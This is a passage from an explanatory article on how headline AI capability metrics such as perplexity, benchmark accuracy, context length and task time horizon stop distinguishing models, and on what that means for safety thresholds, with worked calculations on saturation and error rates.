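# How measures of AI capability lose their relevance, and what that does to safety thresholds

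## What is a headline capability metric, and in what ways can it stop mattering?

A capability metric is a number that describes how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something, such as answer exam questions or repair software. Researchers have proposed hundreds, but at any given time developers, journalists and policymakers quote only a handful as the measure of AI progress. These are the headline metrics. Most of the systems they describe are large language models, which produce text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

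One well-known headline metric is the length of the software tasks that leading AI models can finish. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, plots it on a chart. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly share the chart on X, and publications that cover AI regularly cite it.

Some headline metrics fall out of use because every leading model gets much the same score, others because people lose confidence in what they measure. This matters to more than specialists because the numbers are used for more than comparing products. Companies and governments have also begun to tie safety rules to measurements of AI systems.

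### Capability, metric and threshold

A capability is something a system can do, such as reason through a mathematics problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the social science term "construct" for a theoretical quantity of this kind, which researchers cannot measure directly as they would measure height with a ruler. Instead, they set tasks and score the results, and the score is the metric.

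*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule), to show how an ability is turned into a metric. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric counts answers that exactly match the correct one. Any claim about reasoning in general depends on these problems being a good stand-in for it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Of the 445 benchmarks the paper reviewed, only 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

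A threshold is the value of a metric at which someone has decided to act. Suppose a company decides that any model scoring above 60% on a test of finding software flaws needs tighter security. The capability is skill at finding flaws, the metric is the test score, and the threshold is 60%. The company could raise the threshold to 70% without any change in the model. If the testers corrected mistakes in the answer key, the score would shift while the model's skill stayed the same. And if the test contained only small, tidy programs, a model could become much better at finding flaws in large, messy ones while its score stayed at 95%.

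Scale is a further problem, even for a metric with good construct validity. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that statements about the speed of AI progress need an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. Lewis finds no measure of AI capability with this property. A step from 40% to 50% on a test may be a trivial advance or an enormous one, so a metric can rank models correctly and still give little idea of how far a model is from being dangerous.

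### How developers make a model, and what happens when people use it

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct tokens more likely. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to good grades more frequent. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, credits reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants.

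An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. The software around it, called a harness, runs the commands the model writes and feeds back the results, sometimes for hours. According to Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it.

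Models use a great deal of computation both during training and when people run them. The computation used to run a model is called inference compute. A model uses more of it when it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or tries a problem fifty times, and it often does better as a result.

### Pretraining loss and perplexity

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, meaning text that its developer kept out of the training data, before any further training. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing the same for every token in the text, one takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

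loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gave every token that actually occurred a probability of 1/2, the loss would be ln 2, or 0.693 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). The perplexity would be e^0.693, or 2, meaning the model would be as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Real text mixes easy tokens with hard ones. Three tokens given probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would contribute 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079 nats, for an average loss of 1.386 and a perplexity of 4.

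Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so researchers also call it log-perplexity. Lower is better for both, and they always rank models identically. They show progress on different scales, so a fall of 0.1 nats in loss cuts perplexity by about 9.5%, whatever the starting point.

The same calculation measures compression. A loss of 0.693 nats equals one bit, so an ideal compression program using the predictions of a model with that loss would need about one bit to store each token. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, relies on this equivalence when he describes modern AI as mostly the work of training a compressor, or predictor, on a very large body of data. Loss cannot fall below zero, and its practical floor is somewhat higher, though nobody knows exactly where, because no one could predict every word a person will write.

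### The other headline metrics

Benchmark accuracy is the share of a test's questions that a model answers correctly. It is a bounded metric because it cannot exceed 100%. Context length is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model accepts at one time. Effective context length is the length over which the model still performs a task well, and it can be much shorter.

METR's researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) as the task length, in skilled-human working time, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). These are the times a human programmer would need, and GPT-5 might finish much faster. Time horizon is an unbounded metric because tasks can always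 be longer, although any actual collection of tasks has a longest one.

Reliability is how consistently an agent succeeds across repeated attempts at a task and slight variations of it. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, pass@5 is above 99.9% but pass^5 is only about 33%. Besides consistency, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) considers whether an agent copes with changed conditions, whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. It also warns that a more capable agent is not automatically more reliable.

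Cost per task is what someone pays for a model to finish a task. The score-expenditure curve gives a fuller description by showing a model's score as a function of the money, tokens or time it may use. A capability index combines many benchmarks into an estimate on one scale. The most common example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI.

### Four ways a metric stops mattering

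The clearest way for a headline metric to stop mattering is for scores to approach the test's ceiling. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 that covers subjects from astronomy to international law. Lee notes that no model can honestly score much above 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Once all the leading models score in that narrow band, the differences between them may be noise. A test is saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the best models apart because their scores are near its ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) also defines saturation by the loss of this ability to distinguish top models. People sometimes use the word to mean reaching human level, but a model can match human performance on a test and still have plenty of room to improve.

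A metric can also rise without any improvement in the ability that people care about. The AIME is an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that good results on such problems would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. Context length has a similar problem, because a developer can double the amount of input a model accepts without increasing the length over which it works well.

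A metric can also mislead when developers work to raise it. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers had explicitly targeted these fields, where reinforcement learning works well because a program can check answers automatically. The gains are real, but anyone who takes them as a fair sample of AI progress may overestimate it, because progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

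When a headline capability metric becomes a legal or voluntary limit, a developer can benefit from a bad score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) remarks that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. If one token in a hundred of the held-out text contained a Z, and the model gave each of these a probability of one in a million, they alone would contribute about 0.14 nats to its loss. The model would look weaker than it was and might escape a rule against very low perplexity.

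Other scores depend on an unstated condition, most often the amount of spending allowed. AlphaCode, a programming system that DeepMind presented in 2022, solved close to none of its test problems at the first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Two people could report 15% and 30% for the same system and both be right. Perplexity also has an unstated condition, the tokeniser, which is the program that cuts text into tokens. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz raises this in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 100 nats. If the tokeniser cuts the passage into 100 tokens, the loss per token is 1.0 and the perplexity is about 2.7. If it cuts the passage into 80 longer tokens, the loss per token is 1.25 and the perplexity is about 3.5, though the model has predicted the passage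 equally well.

### Useless for one purpose, useful for another

Whether a metric still matters depends on what someone wants it for. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) distinguishes between developers checking that a change has broken nothing, users who want to rank models, and scientists asking where the field stands. MMLU is now nearly useless for ranking the leading models. But if a small model's MMLU score dropped 20 points after a change in training data, its developer would know something had gone wrong.

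Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. It is also a poor way to rank finished models. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss by definition does not measure.

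In a rule-out test, a model's failure counts as evidence that it lacks some dangerous ability. A test so hard that every model scores near zero cannot rank them, but it can be reassuring, provided the testers tried seriously to get the best out of each model. Once the leading models pass, the test no longer provides reassurance about them, though it may still rule out the danger for weaker models. A pass does not establish that the danger is real, since answering questions about a laboratory procedure is not the same as carrying it out. Evaluators then need more expensive evidence, such as a study of uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it.

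This matters most for safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers tie safeguards or pauses to what their models can do. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger measures. Developers need measurements to notice when a model is nearing a threshold.

### The rough order of succession

Perplexity was the first headline metric, and *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) still described it as commonly reported in evaluations of language models. By then, benchmark accuracy had taken most of the public attention, first on the language-understanding tests GLUE and SuperGLUE and then on MMLU. Developers competed over context length in 2023 and 2024. Time horizon followed in March 2025, and reliability and cost per task gained prominence as agents took on longer work. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed perplexity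 again, this time for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. The periods overlap a good deal. GPT-4.1 received an MMLU score in 2025, the year METR introduced its time horizon. Two days before Pachocki's proposal, METR was still updating its measurements in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

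## Why did benchmark accuracy and context length stop separating the best models?

A benchmark has a limited number of questions, so a model's score depends partly on which questions its makers happened to choose. A model that scores 92% on one set of 500 questions might score 91% or 93% on another set of the same kind and difficulty. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. For a model with accuracy s on n questions:

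standard error = √(s(1 − s) / n)

With s = 0.92 and n = 500, the standard error is about 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. Suppose a second model scores 93%. Its standard error is about 1.1 points, and the standard error of the gap between the two models (the square root of the sum of the two squares) is about 1.7. By convention, researchers treat a gap as real only if it is nearly twice its standard error, which here means 3.3 points. The second model leads by only one point, or five questions. Testers would need about 5,300 questions to establish a lead that small.

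This calculation treats the models as if they had taken separate tests. Both answer the same questions, so a tester can look only at those that one model got right and the other got wrong, but this gives limited help. In the best case for the leader, it gets five questions right that its rival misses, and the rival gets none right that the leader misses. Two equally good models that disagreed on five questions would still split them 5–0, in favor of either model, one time in sixteen.

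Models become harder to tell apart as scores approach 100%, because the room left for improvement shrinks faster than the standard error. A model that scores 50% on 500 questions has 50 points left to gain, or about 22 standard errors. At 92% it has between six and seven standard errors left, and at 98% about three, which leaves little room to separate several models of different ability.

### An index of saturation

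*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* introduces a measure of how saturated a benchmark is. The researchers take the five best scores and divide the gap between first and fifth place by the standard error of that gap. If the result is R, then:

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when first and fifth place have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the uncertainty. The researchers call values of at least 0.7 "high" and values of at least 0.9 "very high".

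MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, scores 0.92. OpenAI's o3 led with 99.2%, and the fifth-best model got 98.2%. The paper gives this one-point gap a standard error of 3.4 points, so R is only 0.30.

That standard error is much larger than the textbook formula would give, because the researchers replaced the number of questions with its square root, counting 500 questions as about 22. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they did not want size to outweigh everything else. With all 500 questions counted, the standard error is 0.7 points, R is 1.4 and the index drops to 0.14, which is low on the paper's scale. Only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same band under the textbook formula, although their order from most to least saturated remains much the same. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for judging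 whether a particular one is saturated. The practical conclusion about MATH-500 holds under either formula, since a gap of 1.4 standard errors still falls short of the conventional standard.

The researchers began with 190 benchmarks from large developers' reports, kept those still widely used, and added others to fill gaps. For each of the resulting 60, all text-based, they recorded 14 properties, such as its age, its languages and who wrote its questions. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60, with 14 rated very high.

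Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a modest difference that is not statistically significant on its own. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Benchmark makers can still act on this finding by including more questions.

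Several safeguards against saturation made little difference. Tests that require a written answer had become saturated about as often as multiple-choice tests. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Private test sets, whose questions the makers keep secret, did no better than public ones. The researchers suggest that developers can tune their models to a familiar type of question without seeing the questions themselves. But their sample contained only four private benchmarks, too few to show that secrecy is useless. Tests written by experts did seem less prone to saturation than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

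### Bunched scores below the ceiling

LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99, higher than MATH-500's. Yet its top five models score only around 79%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* calls this stagnation, meaning that the best models are indistinguishable but not near the maximum score. The models may share a weakness, or the test may be faulty or too noisy to tell them apart. OpenAI found faults of this kind in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, where many of the tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions.

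Scores on a saturated test have no room to rise, but stagnant scores can improve when someone finds a better way to build models. The researchers' conference slides give the first version of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual puzzles, as an example.

The index uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish between the two conditions. The leading scores on the 29 benchmarks are close together, whether high or low, and some of these benchmarks may separate models again. The count therefore does not measure how many skills models have mastered.

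### Wrong answer keys and leaked questions

The calculations so far assume that the answer key is right. That assumption failed for FrontierMath, a collection of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. When the corrected version appeared in June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of problems. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), OpenAI had noticed more mistakes than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems, which mathematicians checked one by one.

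Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 5 questions out of 100. A model that can solve 60% of the problems will lose marks on about 43 questions, 5 of them because of the key. If a model can solve 98%, it will lose marks on only about 7, and most of those losses will come from the same 5 errors in the key.

Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. It occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data, so the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Public benchmarks are especially vulnerable because developers collect much of their training text from the internet. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* cites Balloccu and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples.

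Outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data, but they can sometimes compare a model's results on questions its developer had with its results on questions the developer never saw. This is possible with FrontierMath because OpenAI funded it and received many of the problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, had 48 privately scored problems at the time, and OpenAI had access to 28 of them and their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of those 28 (25%) and 11 of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back (55%). Contamination would have produced the opposite pattern. However, the difference is not statistically significant, and a check this small could miss anything short of severe contamination.

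In the same run, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. FrontierMath's rules allow models to look up papers, but the problem required less mathematics than its author had intended.

### FrontierMath Tier 4, from 5% to 98%

Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025 because models were catching up with the three easier tiers. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems, often spending weeks on each. As henry recalls, Epoch AI's website once suggested that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

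The best score at launch was about 5%, by henry's account. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which would be three problems out of 48. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later recorded 13% for GPT-5 Pro. Fourteen months after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Version of the test |
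|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.3% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | revised, June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | revised, June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | revised, June 2026 |

The models probably improved less than the jump from 38% to 83% suggests. In the June revision, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If correct solutions to those 19 problems earned no credit, even a model that made no mistakes could have scored only 62% on the old version. But fixing the test could not explain most of the rise from 5% to nearly 98%.

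The revised Tier 4 has 41 privately scored problems, so Astra's 97.6% means it solved 40 and Fable 5's 90.2% means it solved 37. By the textbook formula, that three-problem gap is about 1.4 standard errors, the same as the gap between first and fifth place on MATH-500. Astra solved the one problem that had defeated every earlier model, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model, also used the word "saturated". Within days, a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had a perfect score in an Epoch AI test, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4* on the tracking site LLM Reference.

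El Filali and Bedar argue that the best models should start with scores between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark, because one where they start at 80% is already obsolete. Tier 4 met this condition but lasted little more than a year.

Epoch AI's newest test goes further by using problems that no one had solved. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, for a score of 3%, and the four other AI systems solved none. Because the problems were unsolved, there is no answer key that could contain errors, but the test can't rank the four systems that scored zero against one another.

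### What developers no longer report

Developers have responded to saturation by leaving old benchmarks out of their announcements. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compared published scores in August 2026 and found no MMLU or MATH-500 result for any of the four leading models it examined, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Agarwal and Jain caution that developers can omit scores for other reasons, such as cost or marketing.

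Their data also show that a model can look like one of the best on a saturated benchmark and still score far below the best on a harder one. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, scored 98.6% on MATH-500, which would have put it third among the five models used to calculate the saturation index of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder collection of expert questions, it scored 11.2%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7% with tools.

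The replacement benchmarks may soon stop separating the best models too. Agarwal and Jain found a top score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzle test mentioned above. By September, OpenAI was reporting 99.9% for Astra.

### Advertised and effective context length

Context length had no such ceiling. Early language models accepted a few thousand tokens at a time. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all accept up to a million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 English words. The advertised figure no longer separates these models because it is the same for all of them.

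Context length grew largely through engineering. In a standard language model, each token is compared with every token before it, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model also has to keep intermediate results for each token in memory. Engineers made the comparisons faster, reduced the memory they need, and extended the method for tracking each token's position to longer inputs. These changes let models process longer documents with a practical amount of computation and memory.

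A model's effective context length depends on the task and on how large a drop in performance the tester will accept, so no single number describes it. A model might find a name in a million tokens but lose track of an argument after 100,000.

The best-known early test, "needle in a haystack", was easy. A tester hides a sentence such as "The spare key is under the blue flowerpot" in a long, unrelated text, such as a collection of business essays, and then asks where the spare key is. The tester repeats this with texts of different lengths and the sentence at different depths to map where the model fails. Leading models soon found the sentence almost every time, but an ordinary keyword search would do about as well, because the sentence stands out from the text around it, the question repeats its wording, and the answer needs no other information.

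Models did worse on more demanding tests, two of which Qin and colleagues describe. *Lost in the Middle*, published by Liu and colleagues in 2023, found that models did worse when the important information was in the middle of the input. *RULER*, published in 2024, tested models on more than finding a single hidden sentence, and found that the effective context length of most models rarely exceeded half the advertised figure. A model sold as accepting 128,000 tokens could often be relied on for fewer than 64,000.

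### What makes a long document hard

Qin and colleagues investigate why two questions about equally long documents can differ so much in difficulty. They measure three things besides length. Scope is the share of the document that contains the necessary evidence. Dispersion is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. Reasoning depth is the number of steps that must be done in sequence.

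In a document of 100,000 tokens with two relevant passages of 500 tokens each, the scope is 1%. If the passages are 1,000 tokens apart, then 1,000 of the 99,000 irrelevant tokens lie between them, and the dispersion is about 0.01. If they are 49,000 tokens apart, it is about 0.49. If the question is which of two films came out first, and each passage gives one release date, the depth is two, because the model can look up the dates independently, which counts as one step, and then has to compare them. A hidden-sentence test has almost no scope, a dispersion of zero and a depth of one, so it is close to the easiest possible long-document task.

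Four models were tested on 6,550 questions about documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. As documents grew longer, scores fell sharply on questions whose evidence was widely scattered but stayed fairly stable when the evidence was in one place. Scores dropped about as much when the reasoning depth doubled as when the document length doubled.

Each effect is modest on its own. Within a given task, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowered the expected score by 1.7 points for length, 2.1 for scope, 1.6 for depth and 1.1 for dispersion. But the effects add up, and a question that was moderately hard in scope, depth and dispersion was harder than one that was extreme in only one of them. The results are correlations, and the four models did not include Astra or Opus 5.5. The results explain why length alone is a poor guide to difficulty, but they do not show how well the strongest models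 of late 2026 perform.

### How far the gap has closed

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison, testing 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. The tasks include telling eight similar hidden items apart, adding up information from across a text, following links through a network, and understanding large bodies of code. For each length-based task, the paper plots score against input length and takes the average height of the curve. It then compares the overall score for lengths up to 128,000 tokens with the score for lengths up to a million.

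Models lost an average of 24.3% of their score when the range was extended to a million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least, at 8.5%, and a version of GLM-4.7 without extended reasoning lost the most, at 60.5%. Seven models moved at least two places in the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first up to 128,000 tokens, but Opus 4.6 ranked first up to a million.

The averages hide large differences between skills. On inputs of up to a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 out of 100 at learning a task from examples in its input. But on a retrieval test with eight similar items, its score fell from 85 for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens to 50 for inputs of up to a million. The 50 includes the easier, shorter inputs, so the model's average between 128,000 and a million tokens must have been lower, at around 45. Success at finding a single hidden sentence evidently did not carry over to this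 test.

The researchers cut the middle out of any input that was longer than a model could accept. Some of the 24.3% loss therefore comes from models that never received the whole text, so the figure overstates how much models decline within their advertised limits. Averaging across input lengths has the opposite effect, because good results on short inputs partly hide a steep drop on long ones.

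Losses also appear well below a million tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss was 10.4 percentage points. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, lost 26.5, while one model lost nothing. Much of the decline came from invented answers about things not in the documents. GLM 4.5 Air, released in 2025, made up such answers 3.4% of the time with the shorter documents and 12.4% with the longer ones.

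Newer models handle the basic tasks better, but they can still fail when a task gets harder without the text getting longer. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its artificial tasks at 128,000 tokens and tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, among others. Several did quite well on the simplest versions, but every model's scores fell steeply when the tasks became more difficult. Most runs had a limit of 16,000 output tokens, which may have cut some of the reasoning short, so the models might do better with a higher limit.

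The gap between advertised and usable context length has closed for finding one distinctive fact. The best models of early 2026 also kept most of their overall performance across a million tokens, a clear improvement on 2024, when using half the advertised length was a good result. The gap is still wide for the typical model, and even strong models have trouble telling similar items apart or combining evidence from across a text.

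Accuracy and context length stopped separating the best models for different reasons. Accuracy on a given benchmark reached a ceiling, though a harder benchmark can make accuracy informative again for a while, as Tier 4 did for about a year. Context length could keep rising, but it measured only how much text a model could accept. A buyer of a model that accepted ten million tokens would still have to test whether it could connect a clause on the first page of a contract with an exception on page 900.

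## Why does one measure flatten while a closely related one keeps growing?

A model's score on a fixed test can level off while the length of the tasks it can finish keeps doubling. Both follow from the same falling error rate, but the score can't exceed 100%, while task length has no upper limit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematics behind this difference and uses it to ask whether developers with small budgets will ever catch up with the richest ones. It finds that two metrics for the same skill can give opposite answers.

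### From loss to accuracy

The part of pretraining loss above its floor, L, falls as a power law in training compute, which means that every doubling of compute cuts it by the same percentage:

L = A·C^(−α)

Here C is compute, and A and α are positive constants, with α below 1. Fogelson and colleagues treat better chips and better training methods as extra compute, and call the total "effective compute". Fogelson and colleagues estimate, using measurements that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, that halving L takes about 90 times as much compute, so α is about 0.15.

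Since loss is a negative log-probability, the model gives the correct token a probability of e^(−L), ignoring the floor. Suppose an answer has T tokens, all of them must be right, and a mistake on one token does not affect the chance of a mistake on the next. Then:

accuracy = (e^(−L))^T = e^(−LT) = exp(−A·C^(−α)·T)

Accuracy follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. If the answer has 100 tokens and the loss per token (L) is 0.1, accuracy is only 0.005%, and halving the loss raises it to 0.7%. In the middle of the curve, one halving can add 25 points. Above 90%, it adds only a few, because there is little left to gain. Each halving requires the same multiple of compute, so progress looks slow, then fast, then slow again. Fogelson and colleagues cite research that found this shape in real scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks.

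The formula is a simplification. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that pretraining loss is an average over many kinds of document, so the loss on a particular exam answer can be quite different from that average. The formula also leaves out any errors that later training removes.

### From error rate to task length

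The same reasoning applies to a task made up of steps. Suppose each step has a probability ε of going wrong, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. An agent then completes n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to a required success rate q and solving for n gives the longest task the agent can finish at that rate:

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

The approximation works when ε is small, because ln(1 − ε) is then very close to −ε.

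Suppose an agent's error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%. Its success rate on a ten-step task rises from about 90% to 99%, which leaves only one point to gain. But the length of task it finishes half the time grows from about 69 steps to about 693. Another tenfold cut in errors would add 0.9 points to the ten-step score and increase that length to about 6,931 steps.

The table treats each token as a step and follows one imaginary model as its loss halves again and again.

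| Loss per token (L) | Accuracy on a 100-token answer | Answer length it gets right half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 7 tokens |
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 14 tokens |
| 0.025 | 8% | 28 tokens |
| 0.0125 | 29% | 55 tokens |
| 0.0063 | 54% | 111 tokens |
| 0.0031 | 73% | 222 tokens |
| 0.0016 | 86% | 444 tokens |
| 0.0008 | 92% | 887 tokens |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues derived the same formula for task length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They argue that tests of short tasks can make progress seem to be slowing when the length of task a model can complete is still growing exponentially.

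Accuracy itself can also go on an unbounded scale, the "number of nines". An accuracy of 90% has one nine, 99% has two and 99.9% has three. In symbols this is log(1/ε), with logarithms to base 10 and with ε now standing for the chance that the whole answer is wrong. When that chance is small, it is close to LT, so:

log(1/ε) ≈ α·log C − log(AT)

The number of nines therefore rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, while accuracy flattens. If each halving of the error rate takes 90 times the compute, each extra nine would take about three million times the compute. That figure covers only pretraining and assumes a single attempt at each question, so it is not a forecast of the total compute needed for reliability.

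The right scale depends on what the model is for. Someone sorting a hundred product reviews would barely notice a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, but the same rise would cut a bank's mistakes on a million payments from 10,000 to 1,000.

### Where the steps are not independent

One mistake can make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up one at a time. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through fifteen turns without a mistake.

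The researchers then altered the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors a model's past answers contained, the less accurate it was at turn 100. Larger models handled a long record better, but errors in it still made them less accurate. Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, so the assumption of independence may suit reasoning models better than earlier models. The formula can also underestimate an agent's chance of success, because an agent that notices and fixes its mistakes can still complete the task.

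Tasks also differ in how easily they go wrong. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 agent runs and found that success fell geometrically with task length, as the formula predicts, but at different rates for different kinds of task. In the three families that fed the model a stream of steps, success fell fastest where one wrong edit spoiled everything after it.

Averaging over tasks with different error rates can be misleading. Suppose half of a test's tasks have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half 2%. Average success at 100 steps is 52%. If all the tasks shared one constant error rate, success would then fall to 27% at 200 steps. The actual average would be 42%, almost all of it from the easier tasks. Agents would seem to become more dependable as a task went on, although the error rate within each task never changed.

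This problem underlies a dispute over METR's task-length data. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. If so, the tasks it can finish 99% of the time would be about one seventieth as long as those it can finish half the time. Ord dropped the idea in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted curves in which the failure rate appeared to fall during a task.

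Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that such curves cannot establish that the failure rate falls within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks with constant failure rates can produce the same curves. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and Zhao found no evidence of a falling failure rate in them. That result rests on assumptions the data cannot verify, including that repeated runs are independent. Estimates at high reliability also depend heavily on the choice of curve. Ord notes that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 in the task length they give for a 99% success rate.

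### When a fixed budget catches up

Fogelson and colleagues compare a frontier developer, whose training budget grows exponentially, with one whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and published methods. If both start with effective compute C₀, then after t years the fixed-budget developer has a^t·C₀ and the frontier developer has b^t·C₀, where b > a > 1. By the paper's estimates, a is about 3.8 and b is about 11.4.

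Let P(C) be performance on a metric that changes smoothly with compute and never falls as compute grows. The gap between the developers closes if:

P(b^t·C₀) − P(a^t·C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

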